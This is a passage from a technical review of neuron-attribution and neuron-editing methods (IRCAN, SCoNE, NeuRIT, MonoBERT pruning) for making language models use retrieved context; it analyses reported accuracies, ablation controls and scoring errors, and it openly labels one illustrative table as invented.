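|---|---|---|---|
| SCoNE's usual rule, 100 questions | 66.44 | 57.10 | 52.27 |
| Usual rule, 500 questions | 66.94 | 57.50 | 52.63 |
| Usual rule, 1,000 questions | 64.61 | 54.10 | 50.28 |
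| Attribution alone | 64.61 | 54.10 | 50.27 |
| Mean absolute deviation as the variability measure | 64.61 | 54.10 | 50.27 |
| Variability alone | 63.52 | 54.70 | 50.25 |
| Variance as the variability measure | 63.52 | 54.70 | 50.25 |
| Top 80 instead of top 50 | 63.52 | 54.70 | 50.25 |

Different sets of neurons would be very unlikely to give the same accuracy on all three datasets, so attribution alone, mean absolute deviation and the usual rule with 1,000 questions most likely all selected the same five neurons. The difference of 0.01 on HotpotQA could be due to rounding. Variability alone, variance and the top-80 rule probably selected another set of five. The table's eight rows may therefore contain only four different sets.

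The set from 1,000 questions shares three of its five neurons with the usual set. If attribution alone also selects this set, SCoNE's advantage of 1.8 to 3.0 points over attribution alone comes from replacing two neurons. Replacing even one neuron may affect accuracy. When Kim and Park widened the variability window from three questions to ten, at most one of the five neurons changed, yet accuracy fell on all three datasets. With 500 questions, two neurons changed and accuracy rose slightly. Some replacements evidently matter much more than others, so the number of shared neurons is a poor guide to how similar two edits are.

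The drop with 1,000 questions is surprising because more data should make the counts more reliable. If the usual rule converges on the same neurons as attribution alone, the variability criterion makes a difference only in smaller samples. It would also mean that the five neurons that recur most often are not the best five to amplify. With 100 questions, increasing the set from five neurons to 15 changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points on each of the three datasets, which again suggests that a few neurons produce most of the effect.

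Results on a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, also depend oddly on the cutoff. Lists of 20 and 80 neurons led to the same final five, while lists of 50 led to a different five with accuracy 0.7 to 2.3 points higher. Kim and Park use 50 for both models. They compare the settings on three of the datasets from their main results and mention no separate validation data, so part of the advantage of the usual settings may come from choosing them on the test questions.

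The best evidence for SCoNE's stability is that Kim and Park repeated the mining with nine more random samples of 100 HotpotQA questions. The edited models scored between 52.39% and 53.75% on HotpotQA, slightly above the 52.27% from the original sample and clearly above the 50.27% from attribution alone. SCoNE's gain therefore doesn't depend on an unusually favorable original sample. But Kim and Park report only accuracy for these samples, not which neurons were selected, and they test attribution alone on only one sample. Running attribution alone on the same ten samples would show whether the variability criterion consistently finds better neurons or whether the original sample was unusually bad for attribution.

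## Testing the scores and the selected neurons

Researchers need to run two tests before relying on a set of neurons. In the first, they change the neurons and compare the effect on the output with the scores. In the second, they make the same change with relevant and with distracting passages in the prompt and compare the effects. A neuron can pass the first test and fail the second if, for example, changing it lowers the probability of "Honeysuckle Rose" by exactly the predicted amount, but the neuron raises the probability of any film title in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant.

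### Ways to check a score

The check that takes the least computation is the completeness check described earlier, which compares the sum of a layer's scores with the effect of resetting the whole layer. Because it tests only the total, it can't detect that two neurons' scores have been swapped, or that errors of opposite sign have cancelled out.

To check individual scores, researchers have to change individual neurons, and the change has to match the baseline used for scoring. A score measured from the question-only activation predicts the effect of resetting the neuron to that activation, which may differ greatly from the effect of setting it to zero. Shi and colleagues scored neurons from the question-only baseline but tested them by setting their weights to zero. This left accuracy on their knowledge-conflict tasks well below that of the model with the same neurons amplified. Erasing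 the same number of random neurons left accuracy close to the original model's, averaged over ten repetitions. Comparing against the amplified model makes the effect of erasing the selected neurons look larger, because the difference includes the gain from amplifying them. A fall below the original model's accuracy would be stronger evidence. As far as the paper describes them, the random neurons matched the selected ones only in number. Most context-aware candidates were in the top layers, so random neurons from those layers would be a fairer control.

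Testing only the selected neurons would miss any important neurons with low scores. It is better to sample neurons from the whole ranking, say 50 from each quarter. Resetting these 200 neurons one at a time on 100 questions takes 20,000 forward passes. This is less computation than scoring the neurons on those questions, which takes 64,000 gradient computations in Llama-3-8B if the neurons of each layer move together. The researcher can then report the correlation between scores and effects, the average error and how often the sign was wrong. Scores calculated by moving neurons together may differ from the effects of single resets even when the calculation is correct, so the researcher should also reset groups of neurons.

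Deletion curves do this for groups of increasing size. The researcher resets the ten highest-scoring neurons, then the top 20, the top 50 and so on, and plots the output against the number of neurons. With a good ranking, the output falls much earlier than with a random one. The reverse test keeps the top neurons and resets all the others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used both tests on Llama 3.1 8B, setting neurons to their average activation over a dataset. They put the results on a common scale,

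(m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m is the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer. It is m_full in the intact model, m_none with all the neurons at their averages, and m_kept with only some of them left intact. If these values are 4, 0 and 3.6, the kept neurons account for 0.9 of the behaviour. Ideally, the selected neurons score 1 when kept, and the remaining neurons score 0 when the researcher keeps them instead. Arora and colleagues call the second test "completeness", which has nothing to do with the property of integrated gradients.

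Both tests are necessary because neurons can be redundant. If two neurons do the same job, the behaviour can persist whether one of them is kept or removed.

To test whether the scores depend on what the model has learned, the researcher can replace trained weights with random ones and repeat the scoring. Randomising only the layers after the neurons is more informative than randomising the whole model, because neuron 500 in a random layer has nothing in common with neuron 500 in the trained one. The neurons' activations on both prompts then stay the same, but their gradients are no longer related to the answer. If the ranking hardly changes, it mostly reflects how much each activation differs between the prompts, and the researcher could have produced it without gradients. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Kim and Park report such a check.

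### How well gradients predict interventions

Most of the evidence concerns attribution patching, the one-step version of the score, on tasks much simpler than answering from retrieved documents. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared it with other fast approximations to activation patching and found that it did best. They also found that it can make important components look unimportant, either because of the saturation problem described earlier or because a component's effects along two routes nearly cancel, so that a small error in either can hide a real effect. They developed a variant, AtP\*, to correct both failures.

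Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG in the same year. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it uses integrated gradients between two inputs and scores all components at once. It is therefore closer to what IRCAN and its successors probably compute than a method that uses a separate path for each neuron.

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gave attribution methods a common test. In one of its two tracks, researchers submit importance scores for a model's components. The benchmark keeps the top components at various set sizes and measures the area under the resulting curve, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains. In the shared task, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well.

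Attribution patching comes close to the best results on this benchmark. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as confirmation that the method approximates interventions well. That conclusion is too strong for single neurons, because the benchmark tests whether a group of components reproduces a behaviour, and a group can do so even if many of its components' scores are wrong.

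Arora and colleagues tested feed-forward neurons specifically and found that relevance patching (RelP) did better than integrated gradients. The model had to choose between singular and plural verbs after beginnings such as "The parents" and "The parent", with 300 pairs of sentences for scoring and 40 for testing. RelP treats the network's nonlinear operations as linear ones, fixed at their current values, and needs a single backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect results in both tests. The three central studies all use integrated gradients, so RelP may offer them a better ranking with less computation. However, the result may not carry over, because changing one noun in a short sentence is far simpler than adding ten passages to a prompt.

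*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors of individual scores. Zhang and Wang changed components, mainly attention heads, one at a time in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes a sentence with one of two names, and Zhang and Wang swapped the names. In the factual task, they replaced one token with a random one.

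| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | not feasible |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | not feasible |

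The errors for integrated gradients are puzzling. Zhang and Wang gave each head its own path, so the integral exactly equals the effect of the intervention, and more steps should bring the error towards zero. But for Pythia-410M on the name task, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35. Either the output changes so irregularly along the path that 35 steps are too few, or the gradient calculation and the intervention changed slightly different things. The high percentages on the factual tasks may therefore overstate how badly gradients do.

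The scores can rank components more accurately than they estimate the sizes of the effects. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on the factual task with Gemma-2-2B, where the error was over 50%. But individual components can still be ranked far from their true positions. Attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, when its true effect ranked 7th, so a top-20 list would have missed it.

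Zhang and Wang also offer a way to flag doubtful scores. For a single neuron whose activation changes by δ, let M′ and M″ be the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The reliability score is

R = |M″δ²| / (2|M′δ|),

which compares the first term that attribution patching leaves out with its estimate. In the earlier example with neurons a and b, where attribution patching gave a score 66 times too low, R is about 3. The threshold that Zhang and Wang mark is 0.3. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It also raised many false alarms, since only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

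Adding the missing term to the estimate reduced the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but only by 2% to 7% for neurons measured after the nonlinear function, which is where the context studies measure them. Zhang and Wang explain the small reduction for neurons by the output's almost linear dependence on them. If they are right, attribution patching should already be fairly accurate for these neurons, but we can't infer the size of the original errors from a small percentage reduction.

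Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching makes systematic errors for feed-forward neurons in models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. On any one prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. The researchers therefore make 256 exact measurements per layer, some on a sample of neurons from across the ranking and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. They then add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. The correction improves the sizes of the scores more than the choice of neurons, because adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate leaves their order unchanged.

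Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads on a factual task, Zhang and colleagues estimated each head's typical error from a few earlier prompts. Subtracting it reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. Recurring errors could mislead studies that count how often a neuron appears on top-20 lists, because a neuron that the method overestimates for the same reason on every question will keep appearing even if researchers add more questions. The evidence comes from one-step estimates for attention heads, so researchers would have to check whether 20-step scores for neurons have the same problem.

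Attribution patching can agree well with activation patching in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, their results had a correlation of 0.95. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for a type of change whose actual effect was negative.

### When other components compensate

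Ablation can also understate a neuron's role. If another neuron does the same job, as in the example with neurons a and b, resetting only one of them changes very little. Researchers can detect such duplicates by comparing the effect of resetting a group with the sum of the individual effects. In that example, the group effect is 0.881, while the individual effects sum to 0.036.

Ablating a neuron also changes the input to later layers, which may respond by contributing more to the same answer. Normalisation can have a similar effect. Before each attention and feed-forward part, Llama divides the vector by the typical size of its entries. If removing a neuron's contribution makes the vector smaller, dividing by the smaller size makes the remaining contributions larger.

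To measure how later layers respond, a researcher can run the ablation twice. In the first run, the later layers recompute as usual. In the second, the researcher holds their outputs at the original values, so only the neuron's direct contribution disappears. Suppose the logit difference falls by 0.2 in the first run and by 1.0 in the second. The later layers offset 0.8 of the 1.0 drop. They may always partly counteract the neuron, so this need not be a special repair mechanism.

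In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) suspect that MonoBERT has several ways of doing the same thing. When they blocked all attention among the query and passage tokens in every layer, the model's rankings became no better than random on the kind of data it was trained on. On other kinds of data, two versions of MonoBERT kept part of their performance, presumably because the special token that the model uses for its final prediction could still collect information from both texts.

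One ablation in the same study removed less than intended. In MiniLM, a smaller model, the researchers allowed this special token to receive information only from itself, yet the model kept about 80% of its ranking performance. They had set the other attention weights to zero after the model had computed all of them together, so the one remaining weight still depended on the tokens they wanted to exclude.

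For these reasons, a small effect from ablating a neuron is weak evidence that the model does not normally use it. A large effect is more informative, provided that ablating similar, randomly chosen neurons has a much smaller effect.

### Pruning relevance neurons in MonoBERT

The 2024 study *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* scored MonoBERT's neurons separately for the labels "relevant" and "non-relevant", using passages that the model had classified correctly. It counted the outputs of all linear operations as neurons, including those in the attention part. It then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and had the model rerank lists of one relevant passage and 20 others from a keyword search. As a well-matched control, it zeroed the same number of random neurons in the same layers and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

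The metric is nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are closer to the top of the first ten results. The table gives the percentage by which nDCG@10 fell, so negative numbers are improvements. The neurons were selected using scores on MS MARCO, which was also the source of the model's training data. The other domains are lifestyle, recreation, science, technology and writing.

| Neurons set to zero | MS MARCO, top 0.1% | MS MARCO, top 1% | Other domains, top 0.1% | Other domains, top 1% |
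|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Relevant" neurons | 4.9 | 8.9 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| "Non-relevant" neurons | 42.9 | 52.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Highest average of both scores | 29.3 | 37.4 | 18.0 | 33.7 |
| Random neurons | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The "non-relevant" neurons matter for ranking, both in the training domain and outside it. Removing them had a statistically significant effect on MS MARCO and on all five other datasets at both levels. Removing the "relevant" neurons had no significant effect on any of them. When the researchers removed only 0.01% of neurons, about 20, the effect was not significant for any set.

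Removing the "relevant" neurons that were in the top 1% on all eight scoring datasets lowered nDCG@10 by 3.7% on MS MARCO and slightly raised it elsewhere. These sets are smaller than the full top 1%, which may partly explain why removing them had less effect than one might expect. Still, the result is a reason to test recurring neurons instead of assuming they are important.

The two label rankings shared almost no neurons, while NeuRIT's relevant and irrelevant candidates overlapped heavily. The small overlap between the label rankings does not show that MonoBERT has separate neurons for detecting relevance and irrelevance. As with NeuRIT's YES and NO, a neuron that always favours one label can score highly for that label and negatively for the other, even if it responds equally to both kinds of passage.

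nDCG@10 also does not capture effects that leave the order of the passages unchanged, as would happen if removing the "relevant" neurons lowered all passages' scores equally. Reporting the change in the model's scores separately for relevant and non-relevant passages would show whether the two sets of neurons have different roles.

In their 2026 follow-up, Vast and colleagues compared three models but did not repeat the pruning. They scored neurons on the contrast between a relevant and a non-relevant passage for the same query, so they did not need two label rankings. In both MonoBERT models, hardly any neurons were in the top 1% on every dataset outside the training domain, whereas MiniLM had many more. They also doubt that their attribution method always finds meaningful neurons. It gave high scores to attention from the query to the tokens that separate the two texts, but low scores to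 the feed-forward neurons at those positions, where the model would be expected to process any information that had arrived.

### SCoNE's activation test

Kim and Park ran their activation test on 1,000 held-out HotpotQA questions and again on 5,000. The table gives the average activations of the five selected neurons with two gold passages, one gold passage and one distractor, or two distractors. The first three columns of numbers are for the 1,000-question run.

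| Neuron | Two gold | One of each | Two distractors | Gap, 1,000 questions | Gap, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, neuron 3382 | 6.848 | 6.387 | 5.887 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
| Layer 13, neuron 2158 | −1.568 | −1.415 | −1.170 | 0.398 | 0.387 |
| Layer 27, neuron 8140 | −3.373 | −3.433 | −3.513 | 0.140 | 0.115 |
| Layer 21, neuron 12666 | −0.152 | −0.122 | −0.124 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
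| Layer 30, neuron 5035 | 0.188 | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

The gap is the difference between two gold passages and two distractors. It hardly changes with the larger sample, so it is probably not just noise. Neuron 3382 has the largest gap, more than twice the next largest and about 38 times the smallest. Kim and Park do not report how much the activations vary between questions, so we can't tell how well even this neuron separates the two kinds of passage on a single question.

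In four of the five neurons, the average for the mixed prompt lies between the other two. Almost any neuron that responds differently to the two kinds of passage should show this pattern, whatever the reason for the difference, because the mixed prompt contains one passage of each kind. Gold passages may, for example, repeat more names from the question. Random order of the three averages is therefore the wrong comparison, even though it would produce the pattern in at least four of five neurons only 4.5% of the time.

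Kim and Park take the pattern as support for calling the neurons selective. But it shows only a correlation, because a neuron can respond to a difference without affecting the answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* notes that many neurons may likewise respond differently to a singular and a plural noun without affecting the choice of verb. Neuron 3382 is also near the end of a 32-layer model. Its activation may be higher with gold passages because earlier layers have already found the answer.

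SCoNE selects neurons partly by gradients, so the five neurons probably have some effect on the answer. However, the attribution scores compare a prompt with ten passages to one with none, while the activation test compares gold passages with distractors. To test whether the difference in activation affects the answer, a researcher could take the prompt with two gold passages and set neuron 3382 to its value from the prompt with two distractors, a reduction of about 0.96 on average. If the logit difference between the right and wrong answers hardly changes, the neuron's response to the passages has little influence on the choice between them. The researcher should use each question's own value, because the average reduction could hide opposite changes on different questions.

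### A crossed ablation test

A stronger test of selectivity uses two sets of neurons, one that supposedly helps the model use relevant passages and one through which distractors supposedly mislead it. Researchers ablate each set under several kinds of context and check whether the effects follow opposite patterns.

1. Choose both sets on one group of questions and test them on another, with new passages. Each test question needs a gold passage, a distractor that suggests a specific wrong answer, and neutral text to keep the prompts equally long.
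2. Prepare three prompts per question: one with the gold passage, one with the distractor and one with both. Vary the order of the passages.
3. Set each group of neurons to its average activation over all three kinds of prompt. Using the same reference values throughout ensures that the ablation itself does not differ between contexts.
4. Repeat this with 100 random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer and similar typical activations. Matching the activations is important because setting an almost inactive neuron to its average changes very little.
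5. Measure the change in the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the distractor's answer, using the same two answers in all three prompts.

With 400 questions, this takes 123,600 forward passes, including those of the intact model. The numbers in the following table are invented to illustrate possible results.

| Neurons set to their averages (invented data) | Gold passage only | Both passages | Distractor only |
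|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant set | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Distractor set | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Neurons that favour any answer in the prompt | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Neurons that recall the right answer from memory | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Middle 95% of random sets | −0.2 to +0.2 | −0.2 to +0.2 | −0.2 to +0.2 |

The first two rows show opposite patterns, which would support selectivity. Without the relevant set, the model does worse whenever the gold passage is present. Without the distractor set, it does better whenever the distractor is present. Removing either set makes almost no difference when its kind of passage is missing.

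The next two rows show why all three contexts are necessary. Neurons that favour any answer in the prompt look like a relevant set when tested only with gold passages, and like a distractor set when tested only with distractors. Their effects cancel out when both answers are in the prompt. Neurons that recall the answer from memory look like a relevant set in the first two columns but not in the third, where they still help even though no passage supports the answer.

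Removing a set of neurons that helps the model resist distractors would leave the logit difference unchanged with the gold passage alone but lower it whenever a distractor was present. Checking for this pattern would settle whether NeuRIT's irrelevant neurons help the model reject unsupported answers or accept them.

Shi and colleagues, Kim and Park, and the two MonoBERT studies did not run this test. Shi and colleagues ablated their neurons only on questions where the context is treated as correct. Kim and Park varied the passages but did not ablate the neurons. The 2024 MonoBERT study comes closest. It removed "relevant" and "non-relevant" neurons separately, but measured only how the model ranked both kinds of passage together.

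## What amplifying or retraining the neurons shows

IRCAN and SCoNE multiply the selected neurons' weights by a constant, while NeuRIT retrains the neurons along with some whole layers. All three methods raise accuracy in most of the tests their creators report. How much we can learn about the neurons from these gains depends on what the edit does to the model and on whether editing other parts would have raised accuracy as much.

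### What multiplying a neuron's weights does

Shi and colleagues tried factors from 2 to 20, and Kim and Park settled on 7. Neither paper specifies which of a neuron's three sets of weights to multiply. Multiplying only the value vector by 7 makes the neuron's contribution to the layer's output seven times as large. Also multiplying the neuron's row of the up projection by 7 would make the contribution 49 times as large.

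Amplification strengthens a neuron's response to the passages, but also whatever the neuron does on every prompt. Among SCoNE's five neurons, neuron 3382 in layer 30 has the largest gap, averaging 6.85 with gold passages and 5.89 with distractors. Amplifying it by a factor of 7 adds six times these values, or 41.1 and 35.3, so 86% of the increase seen with gold passages also occurs when both passages are distractors. For neuron 8140 in layer 27, the edit adds −20.2 with gold passages and −21.1 with distractors, which is almost the same as adding a fixed vector to the layer's output.

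Researchers could test how much this matters by leaving the neurons' weights unchanged and adding the neurons' average extra output under amplification as a fixed vector on every prompt. If accuracy rose as much as it does with amplification, the gain would not depend on how the neurons respond to particular passages. Neither paper reports this control.

### Amplifying neurons when the context is always right

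IRCAN had its largest effect on MemoTrap, where the prompt specifies an unusual last word for a proverb. The table gives the percentage of answers that used the specified ending, which counts as correct, and the percentage that used the usual ending.

| Model | Specified ending, original | Specified ending, IRCAN | Usual ending, original | Usual ending, IRCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.52 | 56.08 | 50.96 | 18.55 |
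| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.26 | 47.76 | 53.30 | 20.68 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27.08 | 52.24 | 46.70 | 14.29 |
| Amber (7B) | 24.95 | 41.15 | 48.40 | 31.56 |
| Gemma-2B | 23.24 | 24.73 | 35.82 | 30.28 |

In LLaMA-2-7B, the share of answers with neither ending stayed at about 25%, so the gain came from the model giving the specified word instead of the memorised one. Context-aware decoding, which compares the model's output probabilities with and without the context and exaggerates the difference, raised the same model's accuracy to 44.56% without editing any neurons. Using both methods together raised it to 61.83%.

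The results on multiple-choice questions are much less consistent. For these questions, Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that turns the factual question into a question about an opinion.

| Model | COSE_KRE: original | IRCAN | Opinion prompt | ECARE_KRE: original | IRCAN | Opinion prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 35.02 | 39.12 | 35.19 | 75.49 | 77.38 | 63.52 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 36.66 | 45.01 | 35.19 | 55.04 | 76.06 | 55.04 |
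| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 39.93 | 42.72 | 60.23 | 57.40 | 57.87 | 73.80 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 49.75 | 49.26 | 43.21 | 68.90 | 69.84 | 57.12 |

IRCAN improved the two stronger chat models by at most 2.8 points, whereas the opinion prompt improved LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by 16 to 20. Shi and colleagues suggest that the contexts, which ChatGPT wrote, may contain errors that make the right neurons hard to find. That can't be the whole explanation, since IRCAN worked well for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with the same contexts. The opinion prompt's gains also show that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct can follow these contexts.

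Even the gain for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on COSE_KRE does not look like context overriding memory. The model chose the context's answer more often, but it also chose the original answer slightly more often (24.88% of the time instead of 23.40%), so it must have chosen the remaining options less often.

When Shi and colleagues amplified as many random neurons as IRCAN had selected, accuracy stayed close to the original model's, as in the erasure test described earlier. A small disturbance alone therefore does not make a model stop producing the familiar ending.

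The random neurons were still at a disadvantage. Many neurons are almost inactive on a given prompt, and multiplying a tiny output by 7 changes little. Shi and colleagues also searched for the best number of neurons and factor for the selected set, but do not mention a separate search for the random ones. A stricter control would use neurons from the same layers with similar activations, and tune their number and factor separately.

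### Side effects of IRCAN

The edit applies even when the prompt has no context to follow. Shi and colleagues tested the amplified models on six general benchmarks and concluded that IRCAN rarely affects general ability. In seven of the nine models, the average score across the benchmarks fell by no more than about 1.5 points. But some scores on individual benchmarks fell much more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3-8B fell from 50.72% to 36.92% and LLaMA-2-13B from 23.12% to 12.36%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct fell from 65.83% to 57.79%.

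The mathematics results are surprising for neurons that supposedly help a model use its context, because a word problem contains all the numbers the model needs. The neurons may make the model more likely to repeat words and numbers from the prompt, but solving a problem requires new ones at each step. The edit may also disturb long answers more than short ones. Testing amplified random neurons on GSM8K would show whether the harm is specific to the selected neurons, but the controls cover only the knowledge-conflict tasks.

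Models that gain more from the edit do not always lose more elsewhere. LLaMA-2-7B had the largest gain on MemoTrap but lost less than one point on GSM8K. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat changed by at most 0.15 points on any general benchmark, but it gained almost nothing on multiple choice, so its edit may have had very little effect.

### Amplifying five neurons among distractors

Kim and Park tested SCoNE on seven question-answering datasets, with five retrieved passages per question. The table gives the average accuracy and includes PA-RAG, which trains a model to prefer informative, robust and well-cited answers.

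| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 55.14 | 54.79 |
| IRCAN | 57.00 | 54.74 |
| PA-RAG | 58.17 | 54.27 |
| SCoNE | 58.89 | 55.74 |

On Llama, SCoNE did slightly better than PA-RAG without any training. IRCAN's selection gave half SCoNE's gain, although Kim and Park fixed it at five neurons and a factor of 7, whereas IRCAN's creators search for the best setting. Kim and Park tested SCoNE with factors of 3, 5 and 7, and 7 did best overall, so a larger factor might do better. On Qwen, SCoNE gained only one point and IRCAN none.

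Kim and Park also amplified five random sets of five neurons each by the same factor. Accuracy changed by at most 0.35 points on any of three datasets. Every selection rule they compared at this factor, however, including IRCAN's and variability alone, raised HotpotQA accuracy by at least 3.5 points. The attribution scores, from which all these rules start, therefore identify neurons whose amplification affects accuracy. The gain from adding the variability criterion depends on the dataset. Attribution alone gave about two thirds of SCoNE's gain on HotpotQA and half of it on Natural Questions, but none on SciQ.

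### Questions with and without the answer in the passages

Kim and Park split the questions by whether any retrieved passage contains the correct answer:

| Questions | Unedited | IRCAN | SCoNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer present | 78.04 | 80.44 | 82.00 |
| SciQ, answer present | 73.61 | 73.75 | 78.03 |
| HotpotQA, answer present | 72.75 | 76.88 | 79.53 |
| Natural Questions, answer absent | 4.43 | 4.09 | 6.81 |
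| SciQ, answer absent | 8.36 | 7.69 | 8.03 |
| HotpotQA, answer absent | 15.16 | 18.02 | 19.59 |

Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that about 55% of the HotpotQA questions have the answer in the passages. These questions account for 3.7 points of SCoNE's 5.7-point gain on HotpotQA. The other 2.0 points, about a third of the gain, come from questions where no passage states the answer. On Natural Questions, the share from such questions is about 14%.

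Kim and Park interpret the accuracy gains on questions whose passages lack the answer as robustness to noise. They may be right, because a model that ignores distractors may recall the answer from memory, and some passages may contain useful clues. But a model that declines to answer gets no credit, so an edit that only made the model more willing to guess would also raise accuracy. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would distinguish these explanations.

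A second test varied the amount of distraction directly. Kim and Park gave the model two gold passages and up to eight distractors in random order, for the same 1,000 HotpotQA questions:

| Distractors | Unedited | SCoNE | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 84.2 | 3.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 4.4 | 21% |
| 4 | 77.4 | 81.4 | 4.0 | 18% |
| 8 | 75.2 | 80.5 | 5.3 | 21% |

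Eight distractors lowered the unedited model's score by 5.8 points and the edited model's by 3.7. This difference is the best evidence that SCoNE reduces distraction. The gain from the edit was also larger with eight distractors than with none when the gold passages came first or last. But well over half of the largest gain also appears when the prompt has no distractors, and the share of errors that the edit removes hardly depends on the number of distractors. The edit seems mainly to improve answers from passages in general, with a smaller additional benefit against distractors.

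SCoNE's largest gain is on MemoTrap, which has no distracting passages. Accuracy there rose from 49.15% to 65.71% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while IRCAN reached 58.12%. The task requires using a word from the instruction, so this advantage suggests that the variability criterion selects neurons that generally favour what the prompt contains, more than neurons that pick out relevant evidence. The same edit lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions without retrieved passages, from 62.20% to 59.04%.

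### Smaller gains under a model judge

Kim and Park count an answer as correct if it contains the dataset's answer as a substring. They also had GPT-5-mini judge the answers on three datasets, and SCoNE's gains over the unedited Llama model were much smaller:

| Dataset | Gain by substring | Gain by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.63 | 1.66 |
| SciQ | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | 5.72 | 2.25 |
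| Average | 4.12 | 1.60 |

SCoNE's average advantage over IRCAN on these datasets falls from 2.35 points to 0.22, and IRCAN scores slightly higher on HotpotQA. Kim and Park describe SCoNE's advantage as preserved under the judge, which is true of the average but leaves out how small it has become.

Substring matching could explain part of the difference. Longer answers have more chances to include the right string. An answer that names both *Honeysuckle Rose* and *Smokey and the Bandit II* would count as correct, even if the model chose the wrong film. If the correct answer is "no", a refusal such as "There is no information about this" would also count as correct because it contains "no".

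The other possibility is that the edited model copies the wording of the passages more exactly. Suppose the dataset's answer is "New York City", and the unedited model answers "New York". A judge may accept this, but the substring test does not. If the edited model writes "New York City" as the passage does, its substring score rises, but its score from a judge that accepted "New York" stays the same. Neurons that raise the probability of words from the context would have this effect.

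On Natural Questions, PA-RAG scored 5.3 points above the unedited model by substring matching but 1.4 points below it according to the model judge. The judge also makes mistakes, so its lower figures are not necessarily correct. Reporting answer lengths and checking by hand a sample of answers on which the two measures disagree would show how much of each gain is real.

### Retraining in NeuRIT

Lee and colleagues train the model in two stages. In the first, they give it a question and five irrelevant passages and train it to end its output immediately, updating only the weights of the 100 "irrelevant" neurons. This is meant to teach the model to abstain when it has nothing useful to extract.

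In the second stage, the model gets five retrieved passages of mixed quality and learns to write a short summary of the information relevant to the question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the summaries for the training data. This stage updates all 230 selected neurons and every weight in the three layers with the most irrelevant and shared neurons. Most of the trained weights are therefore outside the selected neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the feed-forward parts of three layers have about 528 million weights, some 280 times as many as this stage updates in the 230 neurons.

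The complete method raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 60.07% to 66.28%, ahead of PA-RAG's 64.15%. Lee and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of it and tested the results on five datasets:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.08 |
| Complete NeuRIT | 68.46 |
| Second stage without neuron updates | 68.20 |
| Plain answers instead of summaries | 66.84 |
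| Without the first stage | 66.38 |
| Layers chosen through random neurons | 63.73 |
| LoRA on the same summaries | 62.33 |
| Second stage without layer updates | 61.77 |
| Without the second stage | 61.18 |

LoRA is a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. It produced almost no improvement here, which suggests that the summaries alone do not explain NeuRIT's results.

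Training only the selected neurons in both stages, without updating the layers, leaves the model slightly worse than the unedited one. The method keeps almost its entire gain when it updates the layers but skips the separate neuron updates in the second stage. The neurons are therefore useful mainly for choosing which layers to update. Lee and colleagues similarly describe them as anchors that show where to adapt the model.

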